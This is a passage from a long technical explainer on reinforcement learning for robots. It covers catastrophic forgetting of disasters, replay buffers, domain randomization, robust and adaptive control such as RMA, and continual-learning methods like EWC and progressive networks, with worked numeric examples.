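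Results on the Atari games were more varied. In Asteroids, the method earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, plain DQN never earned any reward in the available time, while the version with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The extra penalties helped there by giving the program more frequent feedback, not by preventing forgetting, because plain DQN had not yet learned anything worth keeping.

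The cart-pole result is similarly ambiguous. Intrinsic fear keeps old crashes in memory, but it also gives a warning before a crash happens. Lipton and colleagues tried improving only memory, by sampling crash states more often when updating the network, and this did no better than plain DQN.

### Pong with learning switched off

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested more directly whether continued learning causes the repeated disasters. They used the video game Pong, in which a paddle returns a ball, and added a rule that the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. Breaking the rule counted as a disaster, which a controller could always avoid by moving the paddle up at the last moment.

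For the first four and a half hours, a person watched and blocked every forbidden move. In one version, a second network trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking, and there were no disasters in Pong. In the other version, the blocking stopped and the controller only received a penalty for disasters. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the controllers achieved, so causing a disaster was never worthwhile. Disasters became much rarer, but their rate settled above zero.

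The controller, trained with a policy-gradient method called A3C, draws its actions at random according to the probabilities its network assigns. An occasional forbidden move might therefore be bad luck and not forgetting. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the controller attempted a forbidden move while the second network was blocking it. They switched off the randomness, the learning or both:

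| Forbidden moves attempted per episode | Still learning | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, removing the randomness made the results worse. Freezing the weights reduced the attempts in both rows. The reduction is only a little over twice its standard error in the top row, but more than four times in the bottom row.

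The researchers also tracked the probability that the network gave to the disastrous action. After the controller had mastered the game, the probability kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 10⁻⁹ the network had learned to avoid the action, so the later rise to 0.3 looks like a real loss rather than something it had never learned. This is the strongest evidence that a controller can forget a disaster while practising a single task.

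Setting the learning rate to zero stops every effect of training, including updates that are too large or too noisy, so it does not establish which effect causes the failures. To show that the missing crash data is responsible, researchers have to change the data and let the learning continue.

The blocking network also takes more human time to train when disasters are rare. Saunders and colleagues needed about 120 labelled disasters, which took one person around four hours to collect because the untrained controller attempted them constantly. A controller that had already learned to avoid disasters would have attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

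### What a buffer should keep

de Bruin (2020), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, changed the data while learning continued, first on a real robot arm with two links. The arm learned with DDPG to move its tip to given positions. Random exploration wore the machine and gradually loosened a screw, so de Bruin reduced the random movements with every episode. This is sensible for the hardware, but it means that the varied early trials soon make way for later ones that all look much alike.

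Training lasted 40 episodes of 30 seconds each, and the buffer had room for six episodes. Two runs kept only the six latest episodes, and both failed completely. Two others kept the first three episodes permanently and used the remaining space for the latest three, and both produced useful controllers. Four runs is a small sample, but de Bruin followed them with simulations that repeated each test 50 times.

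In one simulated task, the controller had to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it first had to swing the pendulum to one side to gain momentum. In the run that de Bruin examined closely, the controller could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes, although it preferred one. The buffer held only the latest 50 episodes, and as exploration declined, those episodes came to show mostly the preferred direction. By episode 390, the network could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way.

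Swinging the pendulum up in either direction earns the same reward, so the controller's preferred direction can change during training. When it did, the updates relied on the critic's estimates for states the critic had not trained on recently. De Bruin found that at episode 507, after a few rapid changes, the controller could no longer balance the pendulum at all. If training had stopped at episode 390, the controller could have performed well from its usual starting states and still failed after a disturbance that required swinging the other way.

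De Bruin tested whether a lack of variety was the cause by replacing some of the stored steps with simulated ones that started from random states or used random actions. This made learning on the pendulum far more stable, especially with small buffers. Keeping old samples instead of new ones did little harm.

Adding random states for variety considerably reduced performance in a second task, in which four electromagnets positioned a steel ball. The magnets' pull changes sharply with position, so the network has to be very accurate where the ball goes, and fitting other positions as well may reduce that accuracy. On the pendulum, variety helped one learning method, DDPG, but seemed to harm another, DQN. DDPG adjusts its controller by following the slope of the critic's estimates across actions, so those estimates must also be right for actions the controller does not take. For DQN, it is enough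 that the best action has the highest estimate, which is close to Lin's reason for leaving bad actions out.

These tests measured average reward, not crashes, but they show that narrow data can cause forgetting within one task and that wider data can prevent it. Old samples matter in the same way when the task changes. SAC again relied on them when Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of their parking tasks.

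### Practising crashes on purpose

A direct way to restore missing crash data is to make the controller crash more often in simulation. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) tried this with a simulated car that had to reach a target while avoiding the boundaries and another moving vehicle. The reward was −1 for a collision and +1 for reaching the target. Trained with PPO, the car learned to drive almost optimally but still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, and Ferguson and Law suspected forgetting.

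They saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward. Each later episode had a set probability of starting from one of these states. The car drove more cautiously and its value estimates changed noticeably, but its average reward did not improve.

This weakens the case that forgetting caused those crashes, but doesn't rule it out. Average reward can stay the same if the car crashes less but also reaches the target less often or more slowly, and Ferguson and Law do not report crash rates separately. Some crashes may also have been unavoidable, because remembering more experience would not remove the randomness in the other vehicle's movement or the errors in the car's position readings, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 in a space only 1 unit wide.

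Restarting from the beginning of an episode is also an indirect way to practise the dangerous situation, which may never arise if the other vehicle moves differently the second time. Starting a few steps before the crash would recreate the situation more reliably.

Together with the failure of Lipton and colleagues' extra crash samples, the result suggests that adding crashes to the data helps only if the samples show the danger while the controller can still avoid it. A more direct test of forgetting would be to save states from well before each recorded crash and check what every later copy of the controller does in them. If no copy avoids the crash, better memory alone will not help.

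### Limiting how far updates spread

Besides changing the data, designers can change the network so that each correction affects fewer other answers. Lan and colleagues did this in 2025 with what they call elephant activation functions. The activation function determines how a unit in the network responds to its input. Theirs is

h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ)

a bell-shaped curve of height h, whose width depends on a and whose steepness depends on d. A unit of this kind responds only within a limited range. For two very different inputs, few units are active for both, and the sum in the formula for spreading corrections is close to zero.

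They trained DQN on four small tasks with buffers ranging from the usual 10,000 steps down to 32. As the buffer shrank, performance stayed high with the new units but dropped significantly with every other type they tried. The new units also helped on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million steps, so a large buffer had not removed the whole problem. However, the units' best width varied from about 0.1 in one game to 1.2 in another.

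Narrower corrections could make a robot perform worse in states that training never covered. Its response in such a state depends on corrections that spread from other states, and these units reduce that spread. The experiments compared returns on the tasks used for training, so they do not show whether the new units would help or harm a controller on an unfamiliar floor.

Some forgetting may be useful. Sanati and colleagues measure forgetting by letting a network train briefly on its own predictions. These contain no new information, so if the predictions change on average, the network has lost something. By this measure, DQN forgets while it learns the ordinary cart-pole task. The forgetting rose while the critic's errors were rising and fell as they settled. In a separate test, networks learned to fit a curve fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting. A controller does have to abandon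 its poor early estimates, but the measure covers all predictions together, so it does not distinguish losing a bad early guess from losing the location of a cliff.

### Choosing when to freeze

Freezing the weights ends the cycle, but the robot keeps any weakness in the copy its makers choose. In the Pong experiment, a copy saved when the probability of the disastrous action was 0.3 would take that action in about three of every ten such situations if it still sampled its actions from its learned probabilities.

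Average return can hide such a weakness, so engineers can compare the copies in test episodes that start from saved danger states. These tests reveal lost skills only in situations the robot has already met and recorded. A frozen controller with an undetected gap also has the same risk of crashing each time it returns to the state where the gap occurs, because it is not updated after a crash.

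## Training in many simulated worlds, and where it stops helping

A controller that has forgotten nothing can still fail on a real robot because the simulator it learned in gets some of the physics wrong. Simulated motors often deliver the commanded force instantly, while real ones lag and weaken. Friction varies from floor to floor, feet sink into soft ground in ways that are hard to compute, and sensors return noisy readings. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap.

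*Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested Rodney Brooks's 1992 warning that programs that worked well in simulation were nearly certain to fail completely on real robots. The researchers measured the motors and sensors of a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across and built a simulator from the results. In it they evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, repeatedly varying the networks that scored better. The simulator had either no noise, as much noise as the real robot, or twice as much. The researchers then ran each network on the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Realistic noise gave the best match, averaging about 8 out of 10 on both tasks, while the other settings averaged between 5.4 and 6.8.

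Some networks depended on the simulator's mistakes. One that evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90° each time, although it could not sense obstacles on one side. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it left the circuit and hit things. Another, evolved with double noise, needed the extra noise to push two weak light readings over a threshold at once. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

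Reinforcement learning also searches through many controllers for the one with the highest simulated return, which is the real return plus the simulator's error. It therefore tends to favour controllers that the simulator overrates, much as Q-learning's maximum favours overrated actions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, saw this effect in a simulator that was a neural network trained on recordings of a two-legged robot. When the recordings all came from one well-trained controller, the network predicted steady walking for another controller that collapsed immediately in an ordinary physics simulator. More varied recordings helped a lot. When 40,000 steps of data came from 320 saved copies of the controller instead of one, the return of controllers trained inside the network rose from 0.15 to 0.90, on a scale that ends near 1.

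### One wrong number

A robot with a single unknown shows how such errors cause failure. Suppose a wheeled robot has to stop on a mark. Its error x is its distance from the mark in metres, and a command u moves it by b times u:

x_next = x + b·u

The number b stands for everything that affects how strongly the robot responds, such as its load, its tyres and its battery. The controller is u = −k·x, where k is the only weight to learn. Putting the two together gives

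x_next = (1 − bk)·x

so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that bk has to lie between 0 and 2.

In a simulator with b = 1, training produces k = 1, so the factor is zero and the robot reaches the mark in one step. If the real robot has b = 2.5, the factor is −1.5. Starting 1 m from the mark, the robot overshoots to 1.5 m on the other side, and its next two steps overshoot again, to 2.25 m and then almost 3.4 m.

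### Averaging over sampled worlds

Domain randomization gives the learner more than one world. At the start of each episode the simulator draws the physics at random from ranges that the designer has chosen, and training maximizes the average

E[ J_w(π) ]

where J_w(π) is the expected return of controller π in world w. A designer can randomize fixed properties, such as a robot's mass, as well as the noise at every step. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing on a different distribution of worlds from the one used in training. In their experiments, choosing a learning algorithm by its training return led to the wrong choice for unfamiliar conditions.

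Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5, and training minimizes the average squared error after one step. The best k is the average of b divided by the average of b²:

k = 1.5/2.583 ≈ 0.58

With this k the error shrinks for every b in the range. But k depends on how common each world is in training. If b is 1 in 99% of episodes and 2.5 in the rest, the same formula gives k ≈ 0.96. The error of the robot with b = 2.5 is then multiplied by about −1.4 at each step, so it grows even though training included that robot. Longer episodes would give the growing error more weight, unless a failure ends the episode with only a modest penalty.

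Randomizing one quantity may also give no protection against changes in another. Suppose the position reading arrives one step late. The error then shrinks only if bk is below 1, so with k = 0.58 it grows for any b above about 1.7. The robot trained on values of b well above that, but never with a delay.

Designers have met both limits in practice. He and Xu (2026) survey 232 works in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* They describe early successes such as an object detector that was trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting, yet located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. They also describe a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics was not enough. The robot's developers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

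### Solving a Rubik's cube with one hand

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is difficult. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes automatic domain randomization, a method OpenAI used to have the program set them instead. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. From time to time the program sets one quantity, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and draws the others at random from their ranges. It moves that edge outward by a fixed step if the controller does well enough over several such tests, and back in if the controller does badly.

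The comparison with hand-chosen ranges used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with at most 50 successes per trial. Both controllers trained for about 14 days. The one trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated scores did not predict which controller would work on the real hand. After much longer training, the automatic method reached 32 successes on the real hand.

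The Rubik's cube was harder. OpenAI gave each controller ten trials with a scramble that takes 26 quarter-turns to solve. No controller trained on hand-chosen ranges got halfway. The best controller, trained for months, got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured how its faces were turned. When the controller had to rely on cameras for this too, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

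OpenAI also re-ran an older block-turning controller with the same weights on the real hand, which had changed since the earlier test. The controller's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. OpenAI attributes the drop to the changes in its equipment, though it could look like forgetting to an outside observer.

### Preparing for the worst world

Robust training maximizes the worst-case return over a set of worlds instead of the average:

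max over π of [ min over w in W of J_w(π) ]

Here W is the uncertainty set, the collection of worlds the designer considers possible.

If b can be anything from 0.5 to 2.5, the slowest progress comes at one end of the range or the other, so the best k gives both ends factors of equal size:

1 − 0.5k = 2.5k − 1, so k = 2/3

The error then falls by at least a third per step anywhere in the range. Extending the range to 3.5 changes the answer to k = 1/2. The table shows the factor that multiplies the error at each step.

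| Controller | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, tuned at b = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | −2.50 |
| k = 2/3, best worst case for 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| k = 1/2, best worst case for 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

At b = 1, the controller with k = 1 needs one step to reach the mark. With k = 2/3 it takes five steps to remove 99% of the error, and with k = 1/2 it takes seven. The robot pays this price on every ordinary run. In return it is safe throughout the chosen range, but not necessarily beyond it. With k = 2/3 it happens to remain stable up to b = 3, although the objective never asked for that, and at b = 3.5 it diverges. (Averaging gave k = 0.58, which is even more cautious than 2/3, so worst-case training does not always produce the more timid controller.)

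Mathematicians study the general problem as the robust Markov decision process, which is much harder than the ordinary one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that even deciding how badly one fixed controller can do may be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Researchers usually make the calculation manageable by assuming rectangularity, under which an imagined opponent picks the physics separately in each state. But the opponent can then combine conditions that never occur together, such as giving the parking robot a heavy load at one spot and a light one a metre further on. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular models are known for excessive caution.

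*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL, searches for the worst case by training two networks against each other. The controller chooses the robot's actions, while an adversary applies forces to destabilize it and receives the negative of the controller's reward. The method doesn't require a list of possible worlds, but the controller only practises against attacks the adversary has found, which may differ from what the robot encounters in use.

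Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, compared ordinary PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, a variant of RARL that trains against several adversaries. Each test ran 25 episodes of the cart-pole task. RARL did best when the motor force was noisy. When the force changed suddenly and stayed changed, PPO kept its score up to about 5 N, much further than the other three, and it was the most robust to lasting changes overall. However, every test began from the same state, and none changed the physics of the cart or pole. In some tests, SAC also scored higher than its rivals because it failed sooner. Still, the results give little reason to expect that training against an adversary will make a controller robust to other disturbances.

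According to He and Xu, worst-case training makes a controller cautious, which helps when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

### Inferring the physics from recent motion

Much of the caution is necessary only because the controller treats every world alike. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a small example. At every second step, a player chooses A or B. In one world, A always earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Without memory, the best worst-case strategy is to choose at random every time. A player with memory chooses at random once, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the worst-case return from about 2.4 to 4.3, out of a possible 4.7.

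The parking robot can do something similar, because a single move reveals b:

b = (x_next − x)/u

Suppose b is 3.5 and the robot begins with the cautious k = 2/3. Starting 1 m from the mark, it overshoots and ends up 1.33 m away on the other side. It then calculates that b = 3.5, switches to k = 1/3.5, and reaches the mark on its next move. If k had stayed at 2/3, each move would have left the robot farther from the mark.

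The calculation works only if the robot moves far enough to measure. If the new position reading is off by 1 cm, the estimate of b after that first move is off by only 0.015. Once the robot is 1 cm from the mark, its commands are so small that the same reading error shifts the estimate by 1.5. OpenAI's robot hand may have had a related problem. Its network had a memory, and in simulation the hand turned the cube faster and dropped it less often as a trial went on. But the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck for several seconds. The researchers suspect that while the cube was nearly motionless, the network's memory lost the information it had stored about how the cube moves. This would be forgetting within an episode, with no change to the weights.

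In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to make such estimates for a four-legged robot. The training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder receives 17 numbers that a real robot could not measure directly, including its load, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. The encoder compresses them into eight numbers for the controller, and PPO trains the two together. In the second stage, another network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of motion and commands. This network trains on walks that the robot makes using its imperfect predictions, because otherwise it would see only smooth walking and get no practice at recovering from a bad estimate. On the real robot, it updates its prediction ten times a second while the controller acts a hundred times a second.

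Kumar and colleagues tested the resulting controller in simulation. The physics settings varied over slightly wider ranges than in training and changed about once every 100 steps. Each figure comes from 3,000 episodes.

| Controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no estimates | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical quantities directly | 56.5% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| RMA with the estimating network switched off | 52.1% |
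| Given the true values | 76.2% |

Estimating the physical quantities directly did worse than not estimating at all. The eight compressed numbers only have to lead to the right action, so the robot need not distinguish between two causes that have the same effect on walking. Even with the true values (last row), the robot failed in 23.8% of episodes, so perfect estimates would remove only about a tenth of RMA's failures. The rest must have other causes, such as terrain the controller cannot handle or changes that are too sudden.

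The real robot weighed 12 kg and had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, yet it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. With the estimating network switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward either. The parking robot example suggests how adaptation can work beyond the trained range. If its estimate of b were capped at 2.5, it would set k = 0.4 at b = 3.5, which would multiply the error by −0.4, so the error would still shrink. A neural network's output for unfamiliar input is less predictable.

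Without a camera, RMA crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, although it had never trained on stairs. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

### Failing inside the trained range

Covering a condition in training does not ensure good behaviour in it. Dai and colleagues compared five approaches on a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and stands on point-like feet. One test added a 15 kg load, and the other lowered the ground's friction coefficient to 0.25. The narrow randomization covered loads up to 3 kg and friction down to 0.4, so both tests lay outside it. The wide one went up to 20 kg and down to 0.05, so both lay inside. The controllers trained in one simulator and took the tests in another, with these success rates over three training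 runs each:

| Approach | 15 kg load | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, with the wide ranges | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Simulator fitted to recorded motion | 96.0% | 0% |
| Learned simulator, then retraining | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The robot trained with wide randomization scored zeros even though it did not fall over. It stayed stable across the whole range by crouching so deeply that it walked on its knees, which Dai and colleagues count as a failure because the task was upright walking. The ranking would be different if the robot only had to avoid falling. The crouch is comparable to a small k, but so extreme that the robot no longer performs the task.

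RMA used the same wide ranges and mostly stayed upright, though its success with the load varied by about 26 percentage points between training runs. Fitting the simulator to recorded motion worked well for the load. For friction, the fit gave 0.89 when the correct value was 0.25, and the controller trained on that value failed every time. A parking robot that mistakes b = 2.5 for b = 1 would fail in the same way, because it would set k = 1. A cautious controller avoids this failure because it doesn't need an estimate.

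The learned simulator in the last row is Dai and colleagues' own method. They collect about 30 minutes of motion from 20 different controllers under the new condition and use it to adjust the neural network that predicts how the robot moves. The controller then retrains inside that network. To stop it from exploiting the network's errors, they subtract reward wherever several versions of the prediction disagree. Without this penalty, success at low friction in a separate simulated test was 77.6%. A moderate penalty raised it to 93.6%, but one ten times stronger lowered it to 60.4%. When retraining used simulated runs of 20 seconds instead of 2, small errors accumulated and success fell to 12.6%.

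These comparisons favour methods that use data from the new condition, which the randomized controllers and RMA did without. The load and friction tests also cover only the condition each controller had just adapted to, so they don't show whether a robot retrained for a 15 kg load still walks well with no load. It may have forgotten how, since retraining changes the network's weights.

### Walking robots in 2025 and 2026

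On the real robot, Dai and colleagues' narrowly randomized controller failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. After retraining, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled sheet. Five trials per condition are enough to show an improvement this large, but too few to establish that the failure rate is low.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows ten of the company's humanoid robots walking with the same network, without adjustment for individual machines. Figure trained the network on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, exposing them to trips, slips and shoves. On the real robots, a fast feedback loop also corrects the motor forces, so the variation in simulation does not have to cover every motor error. The company reports no failure rate, and it cautions that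 a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. Even that guarantee is too strong, because Cyranka and colleagues proved that some controllers fail in the same simulator they were trained in.

Hughes-Castleberry (2026), in *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs*, reports on another robot that has left the laboratory, a four-legged machine that adapts to its surroundings using two gaits it learned beforehand. Such demonstrations show that a controller can cope with a forest, but calculating a failure rate would require counting every attempt. In a survey of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer in robot learning, including transfer from simulation, He and Xu graded one claim from each paper. They found no independent replication that met their definition, and only 15 claims came with a measure of how much the results varied.

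According to *SHOES* (2026), randomization was the standard starting point for legged robots by late 2026. The paper's method trains a controller with PPO in simulation, then continues training on the real robot, which changes the weights again. This is practical because the controller can already walk. Training on the real robot exposes the controller to friction, delays and motor faults that no designer thought to randomize.

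## Controllers that keep learning as conditions change

When training continues on a real robot, the controller adapts to that robot's motors and floor, but each update can also damage what it learned in simulation. Minelli and Vassiliades (2023), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robots*, note that nobody can predict every situation a quadruped robot will meet, and that a controller that has stopped learning cannot improve when something unforeseen happens. For example, a joint may wear out, or the robot may start work on a surface that was not in its simulator.

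A controller that keeps learning has to change enough to handle new conditions while keeping the skills it already has. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A controller with a memory, such as RMA, avoids this dilemma by adapting without changing its weights.

### Measuring what one task does to another

Suppose a controller trains on tasks 1 to T in order. Let R(i, j) be its success rate on task j just after it finishes training on task i, and let b(j) be the success rate of an untrained network on task j. Backward transfer measures how later training changed the earlier skills:

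BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [ R(T, i) − R(i, i) ], summed over i = 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a task before the controller has practised it:

FWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [ R(i − 1, i) − b(i) ], summed over i = 2 to T

Take two cart-pole tasks. In task 1 the controller balances the pole at the centre of the track, and in task 2 it also has to park the cart at a mark near the end. An untrained network succeeds at task 2 in 2% of episodes. After training on task 1, the controller succeeds at task 1 in 95% of episodes and at task 2 in 10%. After training on task 2, it succeeds at task 2 in 90% but at task 1 in only 35%. Then

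BWT = 0.35 − 0.95 = −0.60 and FWT = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08

A negative BWT means forgetting. However, a controller that never learns task 1 has nothing to forget and gets a BWT of zero, so BWT is informative only alongside the success rates. This version of FWT also does not measure any speed-up in learning once practice on the new task begins.

### Four parking spaces in turn

Nolle and colleagues trained controllers on four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 training steps for each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the space: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal or parallel. PPO lost perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. By the end, its success rate on the first three tasks was on average 90 percentage points lower than just after it had learned them (a backward transfer, or BWT, of −0.904). SAC's replay buffer delayed the forgetting but did not prevent it.

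The third method, Drama, learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow, and trains a PPO controller on experience that the model generates. Drama lost perpendicular parking as drastically as plain PPO did, although the car moves in the same way in all four tasks. Nolle and colleagues suggest that even if the model's knowledge of the physics carries over, the controller is still specific to the current task.

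Mixing the four tasks restored single-task success but did not solve parallel parking, which was hard for all three methods even on its own. PPO trained only on parallel parking levelled off at around 60% after a million steps. When the researchers corrected the reward so that the car could face either way, the car learned to stop beside the space. It succeeded only after they also changed the training settings, including the learning rate and batch size. A controller can evidently fail at a new task for reasons unrelated to earlier tasks.

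### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, tries to prevent forgetting by making important weights harder to change. After each task, the program stores the weights and estimates how much each one matters. During later training it minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F(t, i) · (θ_i − θ*(t, i))²

where the sum runs over every earlier task t and every weight i. L_new is the loss on the current task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*(t, i) is its value at the end of task t. The importance F(t, i) is the average squared slope of log π with respect to that weight, so it is large when a small change in the weight would strongly alter the probabilities of the controller's actions. The number λ sets how much the old tasks count.

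Suppose the old task left a weight at 0 and the new task's loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The combined loss is then lowest at

θ = 2/(2 + λF)

With λ = 1, an unimportant weight (F = 0.1) moves to 0.95, almost all the way, while an important one (F = 10) moves only to 0.17. With λ = 10, the important weight moves only to 0.02, but the unimportant one stops at 0.67. Stronger protection therefore slows new learning even in weights the old task hardly used.

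In the parking experiment, EWC improved PPO's backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764 at best, so the controller still lost about 76 percentage points per task. Raising EWC's penalty weight λ from 1 to 10 barely changed backward transfer but halved forward transfer, from 0.062 to 0.031.

One weakness of EWC is that F measures a weight's importance only in the states used to calculate it. Suppose a controller's output is w₁ + w₂θ, where θ is now the pole's lean in degrees. The slope of the output with respect to w₂ is θ, so F for w₂ is the average of θ². If the controller balances well and the lean is usually about 1°, F is about 1, whereas a lean of 10° would give 100. EWC would give w₂ little protection if F were calculated while the pole was well balanced, even though the controller relies heavily on w₂ to recover from a steep lean.

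### Replaying old tasks

Replay protects old skills more directly, although it suits off-policy methods such as SAC and DQN better than PPO. How well it works depends on how much the buffer holds. Denker and Gepperth (2026), in *CRoSS*, trained DQN to move a simulated seven-joint arm to ten target positions in turn, with 5,000 steps for each. DQN reached 100% success on each target when trained on it alone. After training on all ten in sequence, final success averaged about 11% with a buffer of 5,000 steps, 23% with 10,000 and 39% with the largest buffer. The paper gives the largest size as 20,000 in one place and 50,000 in another. A buffer of 50,000 steps would hold the entire sequence, so missing data could not explain the forgetting.

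The same paper includes an experiment with a wheeled robot that follows coloured lines and switches on the right lamp. Each task has four tracks, and the next task replaces one of them, so consecutive tasks share three. The robot's average reward per step on the first task fell from 1.41 just after training to 1.05 after ten tasks and −0.54 after 150. Forgetting can therefore build up even when each change is small.

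A larger buffer can also slow learning. If it holds equal amounts of data from ten tasks and the program samples it evenly, only a tenth of each batch concerns the newest task. Designers can instead keep a small, representative sample of every task, or train a second network to generate imitations of the old data. According to Nolle and colleagues, such generators seem to work well only for small numbers of tasks.

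### Separate weights for each task

A network cannot forget a task if later training never changes the weights used for it. Gai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had a series of faults. In some tasks a leg stopped responding, and in others its commands were reversed or noisy.

The method gives each task a mask that selects 20% of the network's weights. For a new task, a quarter of the selected weights are unused, and training can change them. The rest come from earlier tasks, and the robot can use them, but training can't change them. After each task, the program resets the weights that are still unused to random values so they are ready for new learning.

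The robot kept its performance on earlier faults, while EWC and two similar methods lost much of theirs. Two methods that use old data did better than those three but still declined. But they could store only one recorded run per task, so the comparison shows the limits of a very small memory more than those of replay.

When the robot faced a combination of two faults it already knew, it learned fastest if training began with the weights used for those two. Starting with weights from two unrelated faults was slower than starting without any such preference, so the program has to pick the right skills to reuse.

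Keeping separate weights for each task has two drawbacks. Each new task in this scheme uses about 5% of the network, so the free weights would run out after fewer than 20 tasks. The robot also has to know which mask to apply, and if it misjudges which leg has failed, it will apply the wrong one even though it has kept the right skill.

A progressive network avoids the space limit by adding a new set of weights, called a column, for each task and freezing the old ones. The new column also receives signals from the old column. The output of a layer in the new column is

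h_new = f( W·x_new + U·x_old )

where x_new and x_old are the outputs of the previous layer in the two columns, and f is the activation function. Training adjusts W and U but leaves the old column alone.

Güitta-López, Boal and López-López tested such a network on a simulated robot arm that reached for a red cube using only camera images (*Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks*, 2026). The original column succeeded every time with the usual colours, but a blue cube reduced its success rate to 49.7%. They then froze it and trained a second column in each of three recoloured scenes. Where the second column mastered its new scene, it partly lost the ability to work in the original one, because it now relied less on signals from the frozen column. The frozen column still had the old skill, but the robot would have to switch back to that column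 to use it.

### The order and similarity of tasks

Some training sequences do more harm than others. Minelli and Vassiliades used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, slopes, stairs and tiles, switching terrain every 500 rounds. Throughout training, they tested it on every terrain with learning switched off. Training on one slope generally helped on the other, perhaps because the random speed commands sent the robot both uphill and downhill on each. Training on climbing stairs made it worse at walking on flat ground and slopes.

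The walking robot forgot less when it started with the hardest terrain. But in the parking experiment, controllers that started with the hardest task did worse at perpendicular and diagonal parking than those trained in the original order. Nolle and colleagues suspect that trying to learn parallel parking left a bias that interfered with later learning. The two results may differ because the walking robot picked up useful skills on the difficult terrain, while the parking controllers never properly learned parallel parking.

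Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning in small mazes to test whether a new task causes more forgetting the more it differs from the old one. The program trained for 2,500 episodes on one maze and another 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first. Over 100 trials at each of three maze sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone. The amount of forgetting varied enormously, and there were hints that similarity and maze size jointly affect it.

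The test was not well suited to finding an effect. It measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps to the exit, so an improvement also counted as forgetting. The program also chose its moves partly at random during the tests. Even with perfectly learned values, the correct move ten steps from the exit is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and turning back is worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, so under Graham's settings the program would choose the correct move only about twice as often as turning back. Much of the variation may therefore have been chance. The program also stored a separate number for every move, so, unlike in a neural network, learning one move could not disturb another through shared weights.

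### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first measured this with images, training networks to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy on new pairs fell from as high as 88% early on to about that of a simple linear model, or worse.

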